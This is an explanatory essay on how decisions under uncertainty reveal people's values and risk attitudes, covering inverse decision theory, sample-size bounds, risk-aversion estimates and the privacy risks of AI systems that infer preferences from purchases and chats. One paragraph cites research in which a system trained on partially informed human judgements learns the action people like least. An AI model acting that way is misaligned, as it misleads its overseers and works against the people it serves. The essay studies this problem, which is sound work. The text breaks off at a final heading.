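# How Much Everyday Decisions Under Uncertainty Reveal About a Person's Values to AI Systems

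## What a hedged decision is and what it can show

People make many everyday choices before they know how things will turn out. A driver buys insurance without knowing whether the car will crash, and an office worker with a cough stays home without knowing whether it is infectious. In a hedged decision like these, a person gives something up, such as a premium or a day at the office, to limit the harm from being wrong. How much people give up, and at what odds, depends partly on what they care about, so records of these choices contain some information about their values. An AI system that handles someone's purchases, savings or conversations can try to extract that information. An "inferring system" is any AI system that estimates a person's traits or values from records of what the person did. It often estimates a value tradeoff, which is how much of one good a person will give up for another,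 such as freedom of movement for a lower chance of infecting someone.

Hedged decisions come in two forms. One is a yes-or-no precaution, such as whether to take an umbrella or have a medical test. The other is a split, in which a person divides something between options, such as savings between a bank account and shares. An observer learns only which side of some threshold a person is on from a yes-or-no choice, but can learn more from a single split because it includes an amount.

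### The umbrella

Suppose a woman checks the forecast each morning and takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 30% or more. She can make two mistakes, carrying the umbrella on a dry day or leaving it at home and getting soaked. Her 30% threshold shows how she weighs one mistake against the other.

Out of ten mornings with a 30% chance of rain, on average seven stay dry and three turn wet. If she carries the umbrella on all ten, she carries it needlessly seven times, and if she leaves it at home on all ten, she gets soaked three times. Since 30% is the chance at which she switches, the two policies must seem about equally bad to her, so for her one needless umbrella is 3/7 as bad as one soaking. For any switching point, this ratio is the chance of rain divided by the chance of no rain. Someone who switches at 50% minds both mistakes equally, and someone who switches at 10% thinks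 a needless umbrella is only a ninth as bad as a soaking.

Her choices on days of certain sun or certain rain would have revealed none of this, because everyone leaves the umbrella at home when rain is impossible and nearly everyone takes it when rain is sure, whatever they think of wet clothes. Her choices are informative when rain is uncertain, though each one only limits the range of possible answers. If she takes the umbrella at a 40% chance of rain and leaves it at 20%, her switching point lies somewhere between, so she considers carrying it needlessly between a quarter and two thirds as bad as getting soaked. Observing more of her choices at forecasts between 20% and 40% would narrow that range.

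The pattern holds for more serious choices. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer. They give the example of a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people may disagree, and their answers depend on how they trade individual freedom against public health. Similarly, in a criminal trial, irrefutable evidence and a confession leave little to argue about, while circumstantial evidence reveals how a person weighs convicting the innocent against letting the guilty go.

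### Utility, risk aversion and revealed preference

Decision theorists represent how much a person prefers an outcome as a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. People often depart from this rule, but it makes clear what their choices would show if they followed it.

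The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an umbrella case with a 60% chance of rain and two different sets of utilities. They could belong to two different walkers:

| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of staying dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 2 |
| Utility of staying dry with free hands | 10 | 8 |
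| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |
| Chance of rain at which the walker switches | 50% | 67% |

Both walkers rank the outcomes in the same order, so neither a questionnaire about rankings alone nor a week of sure forecasts could distinguish them. When the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, the first takes the umbrella and the second leaves it. They differ in how much better they consider one outcome than another, and choices under uncertainty reveal that difference.

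Choices about money can measure caution in the same way. Suppose a person can take either $40 for certain or a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, so a person who takes the $40 gives up an average of $10 to avoid uncertainty. Economists call this willingness risk aversion. In terms of utility, the first $40 matters more to this person than the next $60 would. This is common, and it depends on how much the person already has. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper could not. A refusal to gamble may therefore reflect a lack of money as much as a cautious character.

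A split can show more directly how much money a person will give up for safety. Imagine a saver with $100 and an investment equally likely to double or halve. If she invests everything, she ends with $200 or $50, an average of $125. If she invests half and keeps the rest in cash, she ends with $150 or $75, an average of $112.50. She gives up $12.50 on average to raise her worst case from $50 to $75. A neighbour who invests only a quarter ends with $125 or $87.50 and gives up $18.75 on average. If both believe the same odds, one choice from each is enough to show who is more cautious with these sums.

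Economists call the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose "revealed preference." Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists define preferences by what people choose and drop all reference to states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists kept the method without going that far. In its simplest version, if a person picks one thing when another was available, the observer concludes that the person considers the first at least as good. This rule can mislead. The encyclopedia describes a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl, yet takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange. Her taste for apples is the same both times, but an observer who did not know about the manners involved would conclude that her preferences were inconsistent. Choices also depend on what a person believes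 they will bring about. This difficulty grows with the stakes, since choosing a degree course involves far more guesswork about consequences than choosing between two sweets.

### Predicting a trait and recovering a tradeoff

An observer can draw two kinds of inference from a record of choices, and people often confuse them. The first is prediction from correlates. If buyers of a certain kind of car tend to vote for a certain party, an observer who knows how a few thousand of them voted can guess the next buyer's politics without knowing why cars and votes are related. The second is inferring the tradeoff behind a choice, as in the umbrella case. For this, the observer needs to know the options and odds the person faced, but doesn't need anyone's voting record or questionnaire answers.

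Prediction lets an observer sort people. A campaign can choose whom to canvass and a shop whom to send a coupon, and both will do well as long as the old pattern lasts. If the carmaker halves its price and different people start buying, guesses about buyers' politics will go wrong.

Recovery lets an observer predict what a person would do in a new situation. Suppose the woman with the umbrella moves from a dry city, where the chance of rain reaches 30% on one morning in ten, to a wet one, where it does so every other morning. A system that had learned only that she carries an umbrella one day in ten would be badly wrong after the move, while one that had recovered her switching point would be right from the first week. A system that had also learned from the daily forecasts could handle the move too, but by then it would in effect have found her switching point. *The Use of Structural Models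 in Econometrics* (Low and Meghir, 2017) describes how economists can use a model of the mechanism behind people's choices to estimate the effects of a policy that no government has yet tried.

A recovered tradeoff has other uses. Laidlaw and Russell mention checking whether emergency doctors weigh treatment errors in line with their guidelines. They also point out that people's choices serve their own goals imperfectly, so a system that knows someone's goals could suggest a better rule than the one the person follows. This ability would appeal to anyone building an AI assistant. Sellers could also profit from the same knowledge, since a customer who will pay a lot to avoid a small loss is a good prospect for an overpriced warranty.

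Predicting a person's decisions correctly does not prove that a system has recovered their values. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 account of machine learning as a form of statistical inference, two different mechanisms can produce exactly the same forecasts. One woman may carry an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain because she hates getting wet, and another because she thinks forecasters understate the chance. A system could predict both women's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what one of them values.

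### Risk tolerance, politics and health priorities

Three targets recur in work on this kind of inference, and they differ in how close they are to an actual tradeoff.

Risk tolerance is the closest. It is already a tradeoff between a better average outcome and a narrower spread of outcomes, and the saver's split measures it in dollars.

Politics is harder to infer. It can mean how a person weighs one public good against another, such as liberty against protection from disease, or it can mean their party or vote. The example of the traveller in quarantine reveals the first kind. But watching someone stay home with a cough, however often, doesn't directly reveal their party. An observer might work out how much weight that person gives to the risk of infecting others, but could only guess their vote from it, and the guess would be only as good as the correlation between the two.

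Health priorities need the most care, because they are easy to mistake for health conditions. A condition is a fact about the body, such as having cancer, while a priority is a view about which mistake is worse, such as whether a missed cancer is worse than an unneeded operation, and by how much. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how to express a priority as a number. They use the example of prostate biopsy, an invasive and painful procedure that removes tissue to look for cancer and carries a risk of sepsis. Doctor and patient would presumably agree to skip the biopsy at a 1% risk of aggressive cancer and to go ahead at 99%. If they would change their minds at 10%, then by the umbrella arithmetic they regard a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. A younger man with children at school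 might want the biopsy at a lower risk, and a man who dislikes invasive procedures might want it only at a higher one.

Two men with the same blood test result, the same risk and, as far as anyone can tell, the same condition can choose differently because their priorities differ. But a biopsy on a man's medical bill is good evidence that an earlier blood test came back high, and little evidence of his priorities unless the observer also knows how high his risk was when he agreed to the biopsy.

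The switching point also depends on how well the precaution works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. Someone who thinks the two harms equally bad should take it only if their risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the same person should take it from 5% upward. The switching point halves although the person's values stay the same, so a system that ignored the drug's effectiveness would wrongly infer that those values had changed.

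### Who sees the choices

Many organisations see different parts of people's hedged decisions. A shop records that a customer bought an umbrella or a home test, but seldom what risk the customer had in mind. A bank sees how its customers divide their savings. An insurer knows more about the choice than either, because it wrote the list of policies the customer chose from, set the prices and estimated how likely a claim was. A phone platform may hold location records that show whether someone stayed home.

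Chatbots are the newest systems to observe people's decisions. People describe a decision to them while still making it, often including the odds as they understand them and the outcome they fear, neither of which appears on a receipt. Some chatbots can now access users' financial data as well. In May 2026 OpenAI began to let some ChatGPT subscribers in the United States connect their bank accounts. Quartz (2026) reported that the link covers more than 12,000 institutions and lets the chatbot analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not move money. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic's Claude had a similar offer with different privacy settings. The same month OpenAI announced Wallet, a feature that lets its AI agents buy things for a user, according to *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to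 ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026). An agent that makes a purchase can have a record of the whole decision, including the options it did not choose.

The company that collects such records can use them without passing them on. OpenAI also shows advertisements in ChatGPT, and says it can choose them using the current conversation, past chats and the system's stored memory of the user. Advertisers receive only the total numbers of views and clicks. Users can turn personalisation off, but the advertisements will still relate to the subject of the current conversation, according to OpenAI's help page.

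## Why uncertain decisions reveal more than clear ones

An organisation with a record of someone's hedged decisions still needs a way to infer from it how that person trades off one value against another. One method comes from medicine, where researchers wanted to find the weights behind the rules that doctors already followed.

### Working back from what doctors do

Decision theory can tell a clinic which treatment rule is best if the clinic knows how common a disease is, how accurate the tests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Researchers can measure the first two, but it is hard to put a number on a mistake that both harms health and costs money. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, instead started from a treatment rule that doctors widely accept and looked for all the weights on mistakes that would make it the best rule available. Inverse decision theory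 is the study of how to recover the weights a person puts on different mistakes from their decisions under uncertainty.

One example is screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. A woman first has a Pap smear. If it is positive, she has a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument, and if that is positive, a biopsy. Doctors treat her only if the biopsy is positive too. In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) worked backwards through this sequence, taking the tests' accuracy from the literature and from a sample of 624 women. They found that doctors would do better to skip the biopsy if treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy, counting both money and harm to the patient. So if doctors who insist on the biopsy are choosing well, they must consider a needless treatment at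 least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy.

That condition matters. In 2006 Swartz and colleagues found evidence in favour of the standard sequence. A year later the same five researchers concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) that the standard was probably not optimal and that doctors should confirm every positive smear with a biopsy. If so, doctors who follow the standard may not hold the weights that would justify it. Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. An analyst who trusts a rule can learn the weights from it, and an analyst who doubts a rule can check whether anyone could reasonably hold the weights it requires. A system that infers an ordinary person's values from their habits relies on the first use, although few people examine their habits as closely as doctors examine a clinical standard.

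*Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* describes a way to infer how patients value different states of health from the point at which they choose to have a liver transplant from a living donor.

The cervical studies put limits on the weights behind one rule. Laidlaw and Russell asked how many yes-or-no decisions an observer must see to learn a single decision maker's weights to a given precision.

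### Four costs and one number

Consider an office worker with symptoms who must decide whether to stay home. She is either infectious or not, and she either stays home or goes to work, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose they cost her the following amounts, in arbitrary units:

| | She is infectious | She is not infectious |
|---|---|---|
| She stays home | 4 | 3 |
| She goes to work | 11 | 0 |

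She can choose the row but not the column, so only the differences within each column can affect her decision. If she is not infectious, staying home is 3 units worse for her than going to work. If she is infectious, going to work is 7 units worse than staying home. Dividing each difference by their sum, 10, gives 0.3 and 0.7.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that any such table reduces in this way to a single number, the loss parameter c, as long as each mistake is worse than the corresponding right choice. Here c is the relative weight a person gives to avoiding needless action, and 1 − c is the relative weight they give to avoiding a failure to act. For this worker, c is 0.3.

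Let q be the probability that she is infectious. If she stays home, her expected loss is (1 − q)c, because she has made a mistake only if she is not infectious. If she goes to work, it is q(1 − c). Staying home is at least as good when (1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c. She should therefore switch to staying home when q reaches c, so an observer who finds the probability at which she switches has found c. The woman with the umbrella in the previous section, who switched at a 30% chance of rain, also has a c of 0.3.

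Every yes-or-no rule with a fixed cutoff implies a value of c, even if no one considered costs when choosing it. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) shows that the common habit of answering "yes" when the probability is at least 50% implies a c of 0.5.

The reduction to c also leaves out how much the worker minds being ill. Suppose she dreads the illness itself, so that being infectious is another 100 units worse for her whatever she does. The left column becomes 104 and 111, but the difference is still 7, so she behaves exactly as before. Her choices show only how she weighs the two mistakes.

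The same gap appears in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring the rewards someone is pursuing from a sequence of actions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) proves that when a situation includes something people cannot influence, such as the weather, no number of observed decision makers is enough to recover the full set of rewards. For example, watching everyone in a city carry umbrellas would not show how much any of them enjoys sunshine.

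### How many decisions it takes

If an observer knows the worker's probability of being infectious on each occasion and sees what she does, her choices confine c to a range, as with the umbrella. The range narrows only when a new decision falls inside it, so how quickly the observer learns c depends on how often she faces probabilities close to her switching point.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the following number of decisions is enough:

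m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here m is the number of decisions the observer sees, ε is the largest acceptable error in c, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and ln is the natural logarithm. p_c measures how often the person faces a close call. At least a fraction p_c × ε of her decisions must have probabilities within ε above c, and at least the same fraction within ε below it.

To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs to see at least one decision in the narrow band just above c, where she stays home, and one in the band just below, where she goes to work. Each decision has a chance of at least p_c ε of falling in a given band, so the chance that all m decisions miss that band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ e^(−p_c ε m). The chance of missing at least one of the two bands is therefore at most 2e^(−p_c ε m). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

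Suppose the observer wants to estimate the worker's c to within 0.05 with 95% probability, so ε and δ are both 0.05. If her probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 5% of her decisions have probabilities between 25% and 30% and another 5% between 30% and 35%. The formula gives ln(40)/0.05, or about 74 decisions. If close calls are a tenth as common, p_c is 0.1 and the observer needs about 738 decisions.

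Someone who wakes up with symptoms on ten working days a year would take more than seven years to make 74 such decisions, and more than seventy to make 738. An observer's estimate will often be closer than the formula guarantees, because the guarantee has to hold 95% of the time. If the probabilities are evenly spread, after 74 decisions the nearest probability on each side of c is on average only about 0.013 away. But an error of 0.05 can also be too large to be useful. If a patient's true c for a cancer test is 0.06, estimates of 0.01 and 0.11 are both within 0.05 of it. The first implies that a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless procedure, and the second that it is only about 8 times as bad. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 738 decisions even with p_c at 1.

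Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm could do much better. Any method needs a number of decisions that grows in proportion to 1/(p_c ε) and with the logarithm of 1/δ. Two people who switch at 28% and 32% make the same choices except when the probability falls between those values, so their other decisions cannot distinguish them.

### When the outcome is certain

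In the quarantine example from the previous section, suppose that one official has a c of 0.1 and another, who cares more about freedom of movement, has a c of 0.6. If every traveller arrives with a perfectly accurate test result, the two officials' records will match however many travellers arrive. But the officials will disagree about the first traveller who has a 30% chance of being infected.

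Laidlaw and Russell prove that, in general, c is not identifiable if none of the decisions involve uncertainty, so no amount of such data would pin it down to a single value. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a broader result about passive records of a person's life. Suppose two possible people would produce the same records but want different things. A system with only those records must respond to both in the same way, so its chances of being right about each add up to at most one, and it will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. Asking the person directly or changing their situation can help, but a longer record of the same kind cannot.

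Clear decisions also don't reveal a person's attitude to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) describe a person by the rewards they pursue and their attitude to risk. They prove that when the consequences of actions are certain, the attitude to risk doesn't affect what the person does. A cautious saver and a reckless one would both choose the account with the highest guaranteed return.

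These results show that preferences can be easier to infer when people cannot see their situation clearly, but this depends on the risks they face. A 50% risk is the most uncertain in the ordinary sense, yet decisions at that risk reveal almost nothing about someone who would stay home at 5%. To reveal her preferences, she needs to face risks around 5%. The risks must also vary, because a worker who always faces a 30% risk shows only whether her c is above or below 0.3, however many times she decides.

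Uncertainty can also conceal values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who judge an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of what happened. If two outcomes look identical to a person who thinks each equally likely, their judgement reflects only the average value of the two. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person saw and believed could not work out the value of each outcome, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would fit the same judgements. In one example, the ambiguity is great enough that a system trained on these judgements could learn to take the action the person likes least. The office worker avoids this problem because her odds change from one morning to the next, which changes how much each mistake weighs in her decision.

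### People who ignore some of the facts

So far the worker has used everything she knows. Real people often overlook relevant facts, and Laidlaw and Russell also analyze a person who follows the best rule based on only some of the information.

Suppose the worker's chance of being infectious depends on whether she has a fever and whether she has recently been near a sick person. She has had such contact on a quarter of the mornings when she has symptoms, with or without a fever.

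| | Recent contact | No recent contact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| No fever | 25% | 5% | 10% |

Her c is 0.2, but she never thinks about contact. She estimates a 30% risk when she has a fever and a 10% risk when she doesn't, so she stays home exactly when she has a fever. Suppose an observer assumes that she considers both fever and contact. On that assumption, she stays home at a 20% risk when she has a fever but no contact, yet goes to work at a 25% risk when she has had contact but has no fever. No single value of c fits both choices.

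If the observer knows that she ignores contact, the difficulty disappears, because the observer can use the averages in the last column to conclude that c lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The number of decisions needed follows the same formula as before, except that p_c now measures how often the risk, given only the facts she uses, is close to c. Her ignoring information can still slow the observer down. This worker sees only two levels of risk, 10% and 30%, so her choices will never narrow the range further.

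If the observer does not know what she ignores, the observer has to work that out as well. Her choices contain evidence about it, since they change with fever and not with contact. This takes more data, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that a sufficient number grows in proportion to:

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) / p_c

This leaves out some smaller logarithmic factors. The VC dimension, d, measures the variety of rules the person might be following. If she might be ignoring any combination of n facts, d grows roughly in proportion to n. α limits how abruptly rules based on different facts can diverge as c changes. The most important difference from the earlier cases is the term 1/ε². Halving the error takes twice as many decisions in those cases, but can take four times as many here. At an error of 0.05, 1/ε is 20 and 1/ε² is 400.

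Analysts usually have to assume that a person chooses optimally before they can infer anything exactly, so it is surprising that the observer can succeed at all. With uncertain decisions, they can drop that assumption for this kind of mistake, but the person must still make the best use of the facts she does consider, and every choice must follow her rule.

Laidlaw and Russell also discuss people who nearly follow the best rule. Their values are hard to infer, as a simple calculation shows. At a risk of q, the wrong choice increases the worker's expected loss by only the difference between q and c, on a scale where the losses from the two mistakes add up to one. If her risks are evenly spread and she switches at 40% instead of 30%, she loses an average of 0.005 (0.1²/2) per decision. She would hardly notice so small a loss and would have little reason to correct it, but an observer would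 estimate her c as 0.4 instead of 0.3. The decisions that reveal most about her are therefore the ones where she has least reason to be careful. Laidlaw and Russell address this tension between decisions that are easy for people to make and decisions that identify what they want.

### What a split adds

When a person splits money between options, one choice can be enough, under some assumptions, to calculate a measure of risk aversion.

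Suppose an experimenter gives a woman 120 tokens to spend on tickets before tossing a fair coin. A heads ticket costs 2 tokens and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. A tails ticket costs 4 tokens and pays $1 if it lands tails. If she wanted only the highest average payout, she would buy 60 heads tickets, and if she wanted no risk, she would buy 20 of each. She buys 40 heads tickets and 10 tails tickets, a ratio of 4:1, and will receive either $40 or $10.

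If this is the best split for her, she cannot gain by moving a token from one kind of ticket to the other. A token buys half a heads ticket or a quarter of a tails ticket. An extra dollar must therefore be worth half as much to her when she has four times as much money ($40 after heads rather than $10 after tails).

Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth raised to a fixed power. That power is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A person with a coefficient of 0 does not mind risk, and higher values mean more caution. For this woman, 4 raised to the power of the coefficient must equal 2, so her coefficient is 0.5. In general, it is the logarithm of the price ratio divided by the logarithm of the quantity ratio, here ln 2/ln 4. Other people with the same 120 tokens would split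 them differently:

| Heads tickets | Tails tickets | Average payout | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.3 | 3.3 | $28.33 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 10 | $25.00 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 15 | $22.50 | 1 |
| 24.9 | 17.6 | $21.21 | 2 |

A yes-or-no question about the same coin would reveal less. Given a choice between a certain $20 and a toss for $60 or nothing, the woman would take the $20. An observer could then conclude only that her coefficient is above about 0.37, which is also true of the two more cautious people in the table.

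The coefficient calculated from a split is less precise than it looks. If she had bought 42 heads tickets and 9 tails tickets, which also cost 120 tokens, her coefficient would be 0.45, and with 38 and 11 it would be 0.56. What she counts as her wealth matters much more. If she thinks of the $100 in her purse as part of the gamble, she is comparing $140 with $110, and the same purchase implies a coefficient of about 2.9. A split at either extreme gives only a limit on the coefficient, as a yes-or-no choice does.

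One split also cannot test the assumption behind the formula, because any purchase of more heads than tails tickets fits some coefficient. Testing it requires a second split at different prices. If a tails ticket cost three times as much as a heads ticket, a woman with a coefficient of 0.5 should buy nine heads tickets for every tails ticket. If she buys five instead, something in the model is wrong. Researchers have also given language models split allocations to interpret, and a language model's answer to a single split depends on the same assumption.

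Lazzati and Metelli reach a similar conclusion about longer sequences of decisions. Even if an observer knows a person's rewards and complete plan of action in one environment, a set of different attitudes to risk will generally fit that plan. Some of these would give wrong predictions if the odds or payoffs changed. Observing the same person in several environments can narrow the set.

### Choosing the questions

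An observer who can choose the questions learns much faster than one who waits for informative decisions to occur. Suppose a chatbot asked the office worker whether she would stay home at a 50% risk, and she said yes. It could then ask about 25%, and keep halving the remaining range. After four answers, the range would be about 0.06 wide, and its midpoint would be within 0.05 of her true c. A passive observer with evenly spread risks needed about 74 decisions to get that close with 95% probability. The comparison assumes that she would act as she says she would.

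Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, study this approach for investment advice. They begin with a finite list of possible attitudes to risk, one of which belongs to the client. They prove that, under certain conditions, any two attitudes on the list would lead to different choices in some situation. With the tickets, for example, a choice between $20 for certain and a coin toss for $60 or nothing separates a client with a coefficient of 0.25, who would toss the coin, from one with a coefficient of 0.5, who would take the $20. Raising the certain amount to $100 would make the question useless, because everyone would take the $100.

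Cheng and colleagues prove that even random questions will eventually identify the right attitude. They also developed an algorithm that bases each question on the earlier answers, and in simulations it learned significantly faster than random questioning. They suggest that automated investment advisers could use the method in place of a standard questionnaire. However, their clients were simulated, and their proofs assume that the true attitude is on the list, which an adviser could not guarantee for a real person.

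A seller could also use uncertain decisions to learn about a customer's preferences. Laidlaw and Russell warn that better methods for learning preferences could help people manipulate others, and could threaten privacy by exposing preferences that people never chose to share. Informative questions increase the privacy risk because a question about whether someone would go to work with a slight fever does not look like a question about their values.

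### Where the assumptions can fail

All these calculations depend on a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model in their field before an observer draws false conclusions about what someone wants. For yes-or-no precautions, the most important assumptions are about the probabilities, how people use them and how stable c is.

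Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probability behind each decision. This is plausible for a doctor who treats patients based on a test with published accuracy, but much less so for someone with a cough, who may have only a vague idea of the risk. If the worker switches when she thinks the risk is 15%, but the observer's figures are all twice as high as hers, the observer will estimate her c as 0.3 instead of 0.15. An observer who doesn't know her beliefs cannot detect this error from her choices.

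The rule that she acts when q is at least c also assumes that she maximises expected utility, and so gives each probability its true weight. Many people show probability weighting, giving a known probability more or less influence on a choice than its true size warrants. Suppose the worker's c is 0.2, but she treats a known 10% risk as if it were 20%. She will start staying home at 10%. An observer who applies the rule will conclude that she considers a needless day at home a ninth as bad as going to work infectious, when she really considers it a quarter as bad. The observer could still predict correctly that she will stay home at a 12% risk.

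The formula for the number of decisions holds only if c stays the same. But missing a day of work is worse for the worker when she has an important meeting. Suppose her c is 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.6 on meeting days. At a 40% risk she will sometimes stay home and sometimes go to work, and an observer who cannot see her calendar will find that no single switching point fits her choices. With enough data, and if meetings are unrelated to her risk of infection, the observer could learn how often her c is below any given level, but not what it is on a particular day.

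A person's willingness to take risks can also depend on what has already happened. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they have just earned €1,000 than if they have earned nothing. An observer who tracks total earnings, and describes the person's attitude to risk as a function of them, can explain both choices by the same underlying attitude. A system that saw only the final choice would conclude that the person had become more reckless.

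Differences between areas of life are harder to account for. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which measures the risk preferences of AI models, cites several studies to support the view that people's risk preferences are not consistent across domains. If that is right, a system could learn precisely how the worker weighs a day at home against infecting her colleagues and still know little about how she would invest her savings.

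## What choices alone cannot separate: values, beliefs, circumstances and mistakes

The calculations for the office worker relied on knowing what risk she thought she faced. An observer who sees only that she stayed home cannot tell whether she cares a great deal about not infecting her colleagues or simply thinks she probably would infect them. This is the main objection to inferring values from choices, and it applies to most records that shops, banks and insurers hold.

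### One premium, many explanations

Insurance shows the problem in numbers. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, survey how economists infer attitudes to risk from real decisions. They begin with households that might each lose $10,000 and can buy a policy that covers the whole loss. If a household maximises expected utility and its aversion to risk does not depend on its wealth, the most it will pay satisfies:

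exp(rz) = μ exp(rL) + (1 − μ)

Here z is the premium, L is the loss and μ is the chance of the loss. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, r, is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as the household gets richer. At an r of 0.00014, an extra dollar is worth about 13% less to a household after it gains $1,000. A household with an r of 0 cares only about averages and will pay exactly its average loss, μL.

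Suppose a woman will pay at most $1,000. Her decision depends on the chance of loss as she sees it, and each belief she might hold implies a different r:

| Chance of loss, as she sees it | Average loss | Implied r | What she would pay to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $250 | 0.00025 | $125 |
| 5% | $500 | 0.00014 | $68 |
| 7.5% | $750 | 0.00006 | $30 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |

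If she thinks the chance is 5%, she will pay twice her average loss and is clearly risk averse. If she thinks it is 10%, she will pay only a fair price and does not mind risk. The last column shows how much the predictions from these explanations differ when she faces another gamble. An observer who only sees her buy the policy for $1,000 knows even less, because she might have paid more, and watching her renew at the same price for ten years would not help.

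According to Barseghyan and colleagues, researchers usually separate people's beliefs from their attitudes to risk by assuming that people know the true odds. If a woman who is indifferent to risk believes her chance of a loss is 10% when it is really 5%, that assumption makes her look cautious. Other researchers assume that people are indifferent to risk and infer their beliefs from their choices, which would make a cautious woman look pessimistic.

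### Misjudging a risk or overweighting it

She might also know that the chance is 5% but act as if it were 10%, which is called probability weighting. If she mistakenly believed the chance was 10%, that would be risk misperception. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because telling her the true odds would correct a misperception, but if she is overweighting the risk, she already knows them.

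In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people the odds. If they then treat a 3% risk as if it were 7%, they are overweighting the risk, not misjudging it. Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour could come from overweighting or misjudgment, as Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) explain in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*. When only one loss is possible, both explanations replace the true chance with another number and leave the rest of the calculation the same, so choices among insurance policies against that loss cannot distinguish them, however many policies are offered.

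Choices involving two possible losses can separate mistaken beliefs about risk from probability weighting. Suppose a woman insures her car and her home separately. Each policy has a deductible, the part of a loss she pays herself, and a higher deductible means a lower premium. If she misjudges the risks, her mistaken belief about each stays the same whichever loss is worse. But in the standard model of probability weighting, the weight on a loss also depends on whether it is the worse of the two. Let μ₁ be the probability of the worse loss, μ₂ the probability of the milder one, and π the function that turns probabilities into weights. The worse loss gets a weight of π(μ₁), and the milder one gets only what it adds, π(μ₁ + μ₂) − π(μ₁).

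Barseghyan and colleagues use a weighting function based on earlier estimates from insurance data. If each loss has a 9.1% chance, the function gives the worse loss a weight of 14.7% and the two together 19.0%, which leaves 4.2% for the milder one. Suppose a customer who weights losses this way has a $500 home deductible. While her car deductible is below $500, a car accident is the milder loss, so she gives it little weight and has reason to accept a higher deductible for a lower premium. Once her car deductible passes $500, the accident becomes the worse loss, its weight more than triples, and she wants a lower deductible. She therefore tends to choose the same deductible for both. Someone who believed that each loss had a 14.7% chance would not have this tendency.

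To see how large this effect might be, Barseghyan and colleagues simulated two populations of 5,000 people choosing among deductibles of $100, $250, $500 and $1,000. They gave both populations the same distorting function, as mistaken beliefs in one and as decision weights in the other, and matched their overall caution. The correlation between a person's two deductibles was 0.05 among people who misjudged the risks and 0.70 among those who overweighted them. The misperception model, fitted to the second population, produced a correlation of only 0.03 at best. Because it misdescribed how people handled probabilities, it also underestimated their caution, giving a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 21 (99% confidence interval 16 to 36) when the true value was 41.

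These people were simulated and had no other reason to choose matching deductibles, but a real customer might pick $500 twice because it is easy to remember. Some explanations also cannot be separated, no matter how many outcomes a gamble has. In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues show that combining probability weighting with one model of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, produces the same predictions as using a different weighting function alone.

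### Any behaviour fits any goal

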